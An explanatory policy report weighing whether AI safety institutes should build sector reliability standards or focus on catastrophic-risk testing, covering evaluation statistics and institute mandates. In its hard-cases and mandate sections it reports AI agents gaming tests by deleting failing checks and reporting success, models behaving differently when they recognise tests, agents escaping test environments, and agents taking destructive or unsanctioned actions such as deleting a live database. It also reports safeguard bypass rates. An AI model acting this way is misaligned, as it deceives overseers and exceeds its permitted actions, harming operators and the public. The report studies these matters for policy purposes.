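# Should national AI safety institutes set reliability standards for medicine, law and finance, or test only for catastrophic risks?

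## What AI safety institutes are and what the disagreement is about

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways of measuring them, usually without power to enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, and other governments soon followed. The British and American institutes have concentrated on severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Governments and critics disagree about whether the institutes should also work on everyday accuracy, such as how often an AI tool cites a nonexistent court case or recommends the wrong dose to a patient.

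In practice, the question is how a small number of specialists should use their time. Suppose an institute has ten evaluators free for the next three months, and a company is about to release a new model. The evaluators could test whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They would need microbiologists, a set of tasks that follows the steps such a person would have to complete, and many attempts to get around the model's refusals. Or they could build a test of medical advice by collecting questions that patients actually ask, getting doctors to grade the answers, and agreeing on which mistakes are dangerous. Either job could easily take all three months.

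The weapons project is catastrophic-risk testing, meaning tests of whether a model could cause or enable very severe harm. The medical project would be groundwork for a sector reliability standard, meaning an agreed measure, test method or threshold for how often an AI system may err in a given professional use. Ten people is most of the staff at some institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reported that the US institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British one had dozens of researchers and about £100 million. The British institute could perhaps have run both projects at once.

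### From one summit to a network of ten

AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce to build up its own knowledge of the most advanced AI systems, and by the autumn it had decided to make the group permanent. The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). Six days later the government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US Department of Commerce (2023) timed its announcement of an American institute to coincide with the summit and put the institute under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed on 14 February 2024, when its economy ministry set up an institute within an existing information-technology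 agency (METI, *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

Either side of this disagreement can quote *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and 28 countries and the European Union joined. The declaration says that AI is already used in health, education and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. It calls issues such as fairness, accountability and privacy "critically important". It also warns that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it describes a better understanding of those dangers as especially urgent. The joint agenda at the end covers frontier risk, while for everyday risks the declaration acknowledges them and refers to efforts already under way elsewhere.

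By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body, of which the EU, Singapore, Canada and France were the newer four. Iyer (2024) noted in *From Safety to Innovation* that India had just opened a consultation on founding its own. The institutes then formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In its mission statement (2024), the network planned four kinds of joint work: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part.

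A little over a year later, in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two leading members had already renamed themselves. The British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

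The network's new name describes a method that can serve either kind of work, so not much should be read into it. The network's first best-practice guidance, which members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, can also serve either kind. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define what a test is for, how to make results comparable, how to draw out the most a model can do, and what logs to keep. Someone testing a medical chatbot would need to consider all of these too.

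### What the institutes have in common

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and find that they share a basic design. Each is a technical body inside government that works on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and none has regulatory powers.

Government status probably helps the institutes get access, since companies have reason to cooperate with a state that could otherwise legislate, and other agencies can share sensitive information that they would never give to a university. Their narrow job and small size let their experts move quickly in a field that changes every few months. Their lack of legal powers spares them a good deal of bureaucracy and politics, but it also means they have to ask companies for access. The US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In Britain,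 journalists reported that some companies had failed to give the institute the access it sought, but the institute denied this.

The EU's AI Office is the exception, which does much of what an institute does but is also a regulator. It can request information from the companies that provide models and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*).

Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' activities into research, standards work and cooperation, with testing central to all three. Research produces new tests, and standards work turns proven tests into shared procedures. Cooperation covers agreements with companies, joint exercises between institutes, and convening, such as the summits and the international scientific report on AI safety that the UK institute supported. The mix varies by institute. Japan's, for example, said early on that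 it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' tests.

The study is a better guide to how the institutes were designed than to how they perform, because when it appeared the oldest were less than a year old and only the British one had published substantial results. Still, CAISSI's later output fits the study's description. Its testing includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its standards work includes draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is roughly how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027.

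### How a test becomes a rule

People on all sides of this debate use "testing", "standards" and "regulation" loosely, which causes much of the confusion. An imaginary chatbot that tells patients how much of a medicine to take can help show how the three differ.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, a team might put 1,000 dosing questions to a chatbot and have pharmacists mark the answers, 12 of which are dangerous. That result describes one version of one product on one set of questions. If a second team uses its own questions and finds 40 dangerous answers in a rival chatbot, nobody can tell whether the rival is worse or the questions were harder.

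A *technical standard* deals with that problem by setting out an agreed, published way to do or measure something, so that different people get comparable results. For the dosing chatbot, the standard would settle the mix of questions, who marks the answers, which mistakes count as dangerous, and how many questions are enough. The number of questions matters because a chatbot that answers 1,000 without a dangerous mistake could still have a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 answers in a row with no dangerous mistake. The standard may also set a maximum error rate, or it may fix only the method and leave the limit to others.

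Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally write these agreements, and they work slowly because they try to include everyone with a stake. Araujo and colleagues think the institutes would mainly contribute speed and expertise. They also distinguish *developing* a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from *setting* one, which means turning the guideline into something people can act on and often enforce. Only a few institutes planned to set standards. The UK had left that job to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads.

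*Conformity assessment* is the check that a particular product meets the standard. An independent laboratory runs the agreed test on the version of the chatbot the company wants to sell, and issues a certificate if it passes. If the company swaps in a newer model, the certificate doesn't cover it, and someone has to run the test again.

Everything described so far is voluntary. *Regulation* adds legal force, and a *regulator* is a body with the power to apply it. A sector regulator has that power over one field, such as medicines, banking or the legal profession. The medicines regulator might require the certificate before anyone can sell a dosing chatbot, and order the product off the market if patients come to harm. The law can also encourage companies to follow a standard without requiring them to. Under the EU's scheme, as Araujo and colleagues describe it, companies that follow the agreed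 code are presumed to comply with the AI Act, while the others have to prove compliance in some more burdensome way.

Most AI safety institutes run evaluations and help to develop standards, but leave certificates and legal limits to others. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

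Institutes could "set reliability standards" in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, an institute might set a legal maximum error rate for medical chatbots. It would then be acting as a regulator, and outside the EU it would generally need new powers. In the weak sense, it would work out how to measure the error rate and pass the method to ISO or the medicines regulator, which is the kind of work institutes already do on other subjects. The weak version is the realistic proposal, but it would still take the ten evaluators a quarter.

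### The two positions

Advocates of testing only for catastrophic risks argue that institutes should focus on work nobody else can do. Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires very sensitive knowledge, and the UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. Medicine, law and finance already have regulators who know their fields, and Araujo and colleagues expect those agencies to handle AI in their sectors better than a central institute would. Advocates also fear that "safety" will come to cover so much that it means nothing. In March 2024 Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* described a US institute whose mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills, and quoted the investor Mike Solana, who called the mixing of terms "totally absurd". Supporters of the narrow approach also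 worry that a more dangerous model may arrive untested while scarce experts are checking chatbots' legal citations.

Advocates of a broad remit point to the people AI is already harming. *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (Data & Society, 2024), a letter about NIST and its new institute, asked the institute to address the full range of algorithmic harms. It raised the concern that attention to more speculative dangers would crowd out well-known ones and compromise NIST's record of scientific integrity. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, objects to letting a single extreme scenario, human extinction, dominate the discussion, because this sidelines the work of safety and systems engineers. Other critics add that testing a model in isolation reveals little about what happens once a hospital or law firm uses it. In their view, a public body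 that studies only disasters neglects most of what the public would understand by safety.

The term "algorithmic harms" covers discrimination and bias as well as error, so an institute could accept much of the case for a broad remit without ever measuring how often a model gets a drug dose wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, examines the simplest definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. The paper finds this definition in tension with a tendency in the field to describe its goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the simple definition, the weapons test and the medical test are both safety work, which answers the complaint that sector reliability is off-topic but doesn't help the ten evaluators choose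 between the two tests.

Many people hold a mixed view but differ over which work should come first. When the survival of the US institute was in doubt, the newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued for keeping its catastrophic-risk testing and giving it more money, with wider evaluations of what models can do as a longer-term role. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* instead says policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks while resources are tight, but that protective measures will become necessary as systems approach human-level general intelligence. Anyone who takes this second position has to keep checking how close systems are to that level.

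The French member of the network offers advice that suits the mixed camp. According to UK AISI's summary, it recommends that evaluators short of time and expertise start with the decision their work will inform, asking who will make it and which results would change what the decision-maker does next. The weapons test might inform a developer's choice of safeguards before release. The medical test might inform a regulator's choice about what to allow on the market, or a hospital's about what to buy. The weapons test loses much of its value if the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the evaluators found, and so does the medical test if no regulator or hospital is waiting for the answer.

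## How testing for everyday reliability differs from testing for catastrophic risk

A regulator deciding whether to allow a medical chatbot and a developer choosing safeguards need different tests, even if the model is the same.

Reliability testing estimates how often a system errs in normal use. The tester collects cases like the ones real users bring, runs the system as those users would get it, and reports the share of wrong answers. Catastrophic-risk testing estimates the most a model can contribute to very severe harm when a skilled person tries hard. The tester sets a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and keeps changing the instructions, tools and computing budget until the model succeeds or time runs out. *Best Practice* (2026), the institutes' shared guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends mean accuracy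 for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

### From choosing tasks to judging the result

Testers of everyday reliability and testers of catastrophic risk both choose tasks, define a correct answer, run the model, score it and decide what result is acceptable, but they do almost every step differently.

The tasks in a reliability test should resemble what users ask, in roughly the same proportions. A test of the dosing chatbot needs plenty of routine questions about paracetamol, because a set of only difficult cases would exaggerate the error rate. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten everyday scenarios. Three doctors wrote and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. For a catastrophic-risk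 test, the tester works backwards from an attack and picks the steps an attacker is most likely to fail at, however rarely those tasks come up in normal use. UK AISI, for example, has a suite of short hacking exercises and a simulated network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Correct answers in medicine come from experts, who are expensive and sometimes disagree. Bean and colleagues asked four more doctors, who had not written the scenarios, to list the conditions that might explain each one. A cheaper method is to have physicians write a marking guide and a second AI model apply it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* to mark a set of medical conversations called HealthBench. The paper's hacking exercises needed no expert markers, since each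 target contains a hidden piece of text and a program can check whether the model found it. Weapons tests are usually harder to mark. A microbiologist has to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, because trying them out would be dangerous.

The biggest difference is how the tester runs the model. A reliability tester keeps the settings an ordinary user would find, while a catastrophic-risk tester spends much of the effort on *elicitation*, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would.

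Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use during the test. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the hacking exercises only when they could use ten million or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million. But on HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by trying an exploit and seeing whether it gets in. If so, a modest budget may be enough for testing medical advice but will miss a good deal of hacking ability.

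Reliability testers can make their own mistake by creating conditions that no user would meet. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health product 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partially replicated the test on five leading models and found that the required answer format alone could move a model's result on a single case between 0% and 100%. A swing on one case doesn't overturn the 52% figure, but anyone who quotes it should also say what format was used.

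Both kinds of test require a value judgement about what result is acceptable, but reliability testers have more to base it on. They can compare a chatbot with a doctor, a web search or no advice at all, and a regulator can weigh its errors against the people it helps. Other industries have also set numerical limits, such as the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has an equivalent figure for how often a model may help with a biological weapon. A worrying result is instead a sign to the developer or the government that stronger safeguards are due, and techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI intended its evaluations as early warnings of this kind.

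### How many cases a reliability test needs

Suppose a legal research tool gives wrong answers about 5% of the time, and a tester wants to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If the cases are independent, the usual formula for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate, d is the margin, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.01, n comes to about 1,825. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each answer, that is about 300 hours of work. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of cases, to about 7,300. Comparing two products is also expensive: to have an 80% chance of detecting that one tool errs 5% of the time and its rival 4%, a tester needs about 6,700 cases for each.

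A dosing chatbot can make no errors in testing and still make them in use. If its error rate is p, the chance that it answers n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even after 300 cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o missed none of 28 emergencies, but the confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 87.7% to 100%, so it might miss as many as one emergency in eight. It also chose the right level of urgency in only 42% of the 112 cases. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies either, so a reliability test also has to count false alarms.

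All these calculations assume independent cases, and real test sets often fall short. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 960 responses, but from only 60 underlying cases. That design works well for finding out what changes the advice, such as a relative who plays down the symptoms. It works less well for estimating an overall error rate, because a model that gets one version of a case wrong will probably get other versions wrong too. If the correlation between versions were 0.5, the 960 responses would be worth only about 113 independent cases. (NIST has published statistical guidance on measuring this sort of uncertainty.)

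### Why a low success rate does not reassure

A low average success rate can make a model look incapable of a dangerous task even when it is likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and anyone who can write a short script can make 100 attempts.

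The same arithmetic applies to medical errors. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to 2% of patients will almost certainly harm someone before long. A regulator might still accept a small rate of harm from a product that helps far more people than it hurts, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one success.

An average success rate can also hide a few very effective prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own probability of producing the harmful output, and finds that much of the risk often comes from the prompts with the highest probabilities. If 999 out of 1,000 prompts never work and one works half the time, the average success rate is 0.05%, but an attacker who finds the one that works and uses it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

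Jones and colleagues try to estimate how risky the worst prompts are without running them all. They measure how quickly the highest probabilities of harmful output rise as a small test set grows, then extend the trend. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. That is impressive for so little data, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about weapons.

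The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success, and either assumption may be wrong. A model that lacks some vital piece of knowledge will fail every attempt for the same reason. A hacker can easily discard 98 failed exploits because a working one opens the system, but someone with 100 sets of laboratory instructions, two of which would work, may have no way to tell which two. McFadyen and colleagues ran their medical, mathematical and software tests both ways, sometimes telling the model whether each answer was correct and sometimes only that they had saved it. They ran the hacking tests only with feedback, which is probably realistic for hacking but would overstate a model's ability on a biological task.

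Attackers may also need consistency. If an attack has 32 steps and allows only one try at each, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about half the time. UK AISI accordingly tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability. Reliability testing can therefore be part of catastrophic-risk testing when it measures how reliably a model can do damage.

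*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a model succeeds at a task, the result establishes a lower bound on what it can do. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. Reliability testers can narrow their uncertainty by running more cases, but extra cases don't give catastrophic-risk testers a confidence interval for the chance that someone more skilled will find a method they missed.

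### The model, the product and the user

A tool's accuracy depends on the model, how the company builds the tool around it, and what the user tells it. The company writes the standing instructions, connects databases, adds filters and decides when the tool should refer the user to a human. A legal tool that looks up every citation in a case database should invent fewer cases than the same model answering from memory. Either can give bad advice if the user leaves out an important fact.

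Bean and colleagues measured how models' accuracy on medical scenarios changes when members of the public use them. They gave the full scenarios to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Then they recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave some of them the same models to consult. Those participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do next, such as whether to call an ambulance.

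The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two users described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

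Tests without real users did not reveal the problem. In several cases, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another AI model, did better than real people, and their results varied less. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the measured gap is probably out of date.

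Some gap seems likely to remain because, as *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains, tests of medical AI usually begin after somebody has turned a patient's complaint into a tidy case description. Producing that description is a large part of diagnosis. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, doctors who had only read the referral letter and taken the patient's history reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

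A test of the model alone can't certify a medical or legal tool, because a good result doesn't show how well the finished product will work for its actual users. A bad result might still be enough to reject the model. An institute could measure the model and publish a method for testing products, but a hospital or vendor would still have to apply that method to its own system. NIST has taken roughly this approach in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method that organisations can use to build tests around their own needs.

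Testing a model without the product built around it makes more sense for catastrophic risks such as weapons than for reliability in medicine, because attackers will try to get around any safeguards. They can trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, and if the company has published the model itself, they can remove them altogether.

The user still matters in testing for catastrophic risk. If people struggle to get a diagnosis from a model that can produce the correct one, a novice may also struggle to make a working weapon with a model's help. Uplift studies examine this by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have, for example, only a web search. The trial by Bean and colleagues has essentially the same design, with patients in place of would-be attackers.

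### Four hard cases

Most tests clearly fit one of the two definitions, but some failures have features of both. It helps to consider how severe the harm is, whether anyone intends it, how many people it reaches at once and whether anyone can undo it.

| Case | Severity | Intent | Scale | Reversibility | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment agent moves money wrongly at many banks | Small per payment, large in total | None | Many banks at once | Mostly reversible if someone notices quickly | Reliability, with added tests for shared failures |
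| A health chatbot encourages self-harm | Possible death | Usually none | One user at a time, but many users | Irreversible | Reliability, with a very low limit |
| An agent hides a failed task | Often minor | Unclear | Varies | Usually reversible once someone finds out | Both |
| An attacker uses AI against a hospital | Possible deaths | Deliberate | One hospital or many | Partly reversible | Catastrophic risk |

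An ordinary reliability test would miss the most serious risk of a payment agent, which is that it could fail at many banks at once. Suppose 100 banks each use an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about one bank's agent fails on a typical day and the other banks can carry on. If all the banks use the same model and the same conditions cause it to fail, all 100 agents could fail together on one day in a hundred. Each bank would measure the same 1% failure rate in either case.

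Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a single agent, since an average could hide the danger of one that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. The real incidents they cite are less severe. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. The banking case is closer to a catastrophic risk because of its scale, but skilled elicitation wouldn't help much, because the missing fact is how many banks depend on the same model. A financial regulator is better placed to find that out than an AI safety institute.

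The self-harm case is as severe and irreversible as any harm to one person. It still belongs mainly under reliability testing, because it arises in ordinary use and usually involves someone who isn't trying to defeat the system. Its maximum acceptable failure rate also needs to be much lower than for most errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, so even a very rare failure could affect many people.

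An average error rate is a poor guide here too. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis messages appeared unpredictably when users described suicidal thoughts, and more often when users mentioned no specific method than when they named one. This is backwards, because a specific plan is normally a sign of greater danger. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a live chatbot that failed to start its emergency procedure after an explicitly suicidal message. The evaluators discovered this only when they reviewed past conversations. Testers need some of the persistence of catastrophic-risk testers to find such failures before release, using long conversations and many different wordings.

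The distinction between everyday errors and catastrophic risks works worst for an agent that hides a failed task. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a program, so it deletes the check that the program keeps failing and reports success. The International Network lists this among the common ways that models cheat on evaluations. At first it may only waste someone's afternoon, which would make it an everyday error. But people supervise agents partly by reading their reports, so the same habit in a more capable agent could contribute to a loss of control.

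Hidden failures can make the error rate in a reliability test look too low, and a model that acts differently when it recognises a test for catastrophic risk might conceal a dangerous ability. The network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The hospital attack could kill patients, but so could the hospital's own AI agent if it wiped the same records by mistake. The attack is a case for catastrophic-risk testing, while finding the agent's fault would be a job for reliability testers. The choice of test here depends on intent, because an attacker searches for the worst case, while an accident would reach it only by chance.

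Intent is a less useful distinction when a model attacks something without being asked. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October 2026 UK AISI published an analysis of why another model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain. These incidents involved no malicious user, but "error" doesn't describe them well either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists unintended actions separately from both misuse and malfunction. To catch such actions, testers would have to watch agents do long, ordinary tasks, as reliability testers would, while looking for the harms that concern catastrophic-risk testers.

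## What the US and UK institutes are told to do

Neither the American nor the British government has told its institute to set accuracy standards for medicine, law or finance. The American institute, CAISI, could still do some of the groundwork, because its duties include helping industry develop voluntary standards on any subject. UK AISI has a narrower remit, but it still extends well beyond catastrophic risks, because the British government has also asked the institute to study crimes such as fraud.

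### Three names in three years

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the Trump administration planned to rename it, and that an early draft of the announcement kept largely the same responsibilities. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, he had said that people needed somewhere to ask whether anyone had checked a model, but that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

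The latest name dates from the end of September or the first days of October 2026. The centre published an assessment of a Chinese model under its old name on 17 September, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) still used that name on 29 September. On 30 September, IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that the president would officially rename AI, and by that afternoon NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) links the term to a September executive order. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre CAISSI.

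So the new name reflects the president's preferred word for AI, and doesn't mean that the centre now studies only superhuman systems. Its duties have hardly changed. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, and ETCentric reproduced parts of the June 2025 list, and these match the current list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference is that the older text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the centre's partner on standards, while the current text mentions only "NIST staff".

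The mandate changed more when the institute went from its first name to its second. In early 2024, Semafor counted privacy and workforce skills as part of the mandate, but neither is on the current list.

### CAISSI's six duties

NIST describes CAISSI as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and lists six duties.

| Duty | Is it about national security? | Room for work on sector reliability |
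|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Partly | The most, since the standards could cover any subject |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Yes | Little |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition | Partly | Some, if comparisons include professional tasks |
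| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Yes | Almost none |
| Develop and run tests with other federal agencies | Mostly | Some, since CAISSI may add agencies to those named |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and secure US dominance of international standards | No, mainly trade | Some, but with a reason to avoid strict rules |

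The second duty shows CAISI's priorities most clearly. In its national security tests, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The duty covers only capabilities that may threaten national security, so it excludes a chatbot's dosing mistakes, however well documented. Medical errors are nonetheless easier to demonstrate than the risk of biological weapons, since researchers can already point to patients who got bad advice.

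Loss of control is missing from the examples too, but CAISSI has taken it up, even though an official who thought the danger speculative could have used the word "demonstrable" to exclude it. In October 2026 CAISSI joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. By then agents had reportedly broken out of a test environment, which made the risk much easier to demonstrate. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The practices cover every stage, from technical controls before an incident to notifying the government afterwards.

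The first duty matters most for sector reliability. Its first half is about security, but its second half lets CAISSI help industry develop voluntary standards, without specifying their subject. That seems to be enough authority to set standards in the weak sense, such as working out how to measure a dosing chatbot's error rate. But CAISSI only assists. If the companies that sell medical chatbots don't want a common measure, perhaps because some would score badly, this duty gives CAISSI no way to make them adopt one.

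CAISI would also have to find new partners. The fifth duty lists the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but no medical or financial regulator. For security work, the centre already has a standing group, the TRAINS taskforce, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members included the National Institutes of Health, but it funds and carries out medical research and doesn't decide which medical products Americans can buy. Evaluators can ask colleagues on the taskforce whether a laboratory protocol would work, but they have no equivalent group to ask which dosing mistakes a regulator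 would consider dangerous.

The sixth duty could lead CAISI to set sector standards or to avoid them. If it publishes a demanding test for medical chatbots, a foreign government might make passing that test a condition of sale, and American companies could complain that CAISI had helped create the kind of burden it is supposed to resist. But if CAISI publishes nothing, another country may write the method that everyone ends up using, and the US would lose the dominance of standards that the same duty calls for. An administration that worries mainly about regulation will probably keep CAISI away from sector thresholds, while one that worries mainly about competition has a reason to set them before other countries do.

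### What CAISSI does in practice

Most of the testing that CAISI has made public concerns security. NIST lists joint tests with the British institute and assessments of Chinese models, starting with several from DeepSeek, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 assessment covered the model's hacking ability and came out just under five weeks after the model's release. The danger it addressed was real, because Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

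CAISI carries out two of its duties through assessments like these. It warns defenders about a dangerous capability, and it tells the government how far Chinese developers have got. The second duty isn't catastrophic-risk testing, but it takes up the same evaluators' time. Someone who wants CAISI to work only on catastrophic risks should therefore object to some of its work on international competition as well as to any future work on medical chatbots.

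CAISI also has a part in the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In the same month, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

CAISI has come closest to addressing reliability in particular sectors with the AI Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026. NIST argued in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that businesses may hold back from using agents if they doubt the agents' reliability. It planned to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. CAISI also planned to hold listening sessions from April on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI, and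 to use them to choose "concrete projects".

Most of this concerns how agents connect to other systems and prove who they are acting for. A bank needs both, and has to know, for example, which customer authorised a payment that an agent orders. But an agent with perfect credentials can still pay the wrong person, and an identity standard wouldn't show how often that happens. The listening sessions might lead to work on error rates if enough banks or hospitals name errors as their main obstacle.

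Because the initiative aims to increase adoption, it is more likely to address errors that discourage use. A law firm that gets into trouble over an invented case will stop using the tool, so the vendor has a reason to fix the problem and industry has a reason to want a standard. But a patient who gets slightly wrong advice may never find out. Such errors don't slow adoption much, and a programme that starts by asking businesses about barriers to adoption could easily miss them.

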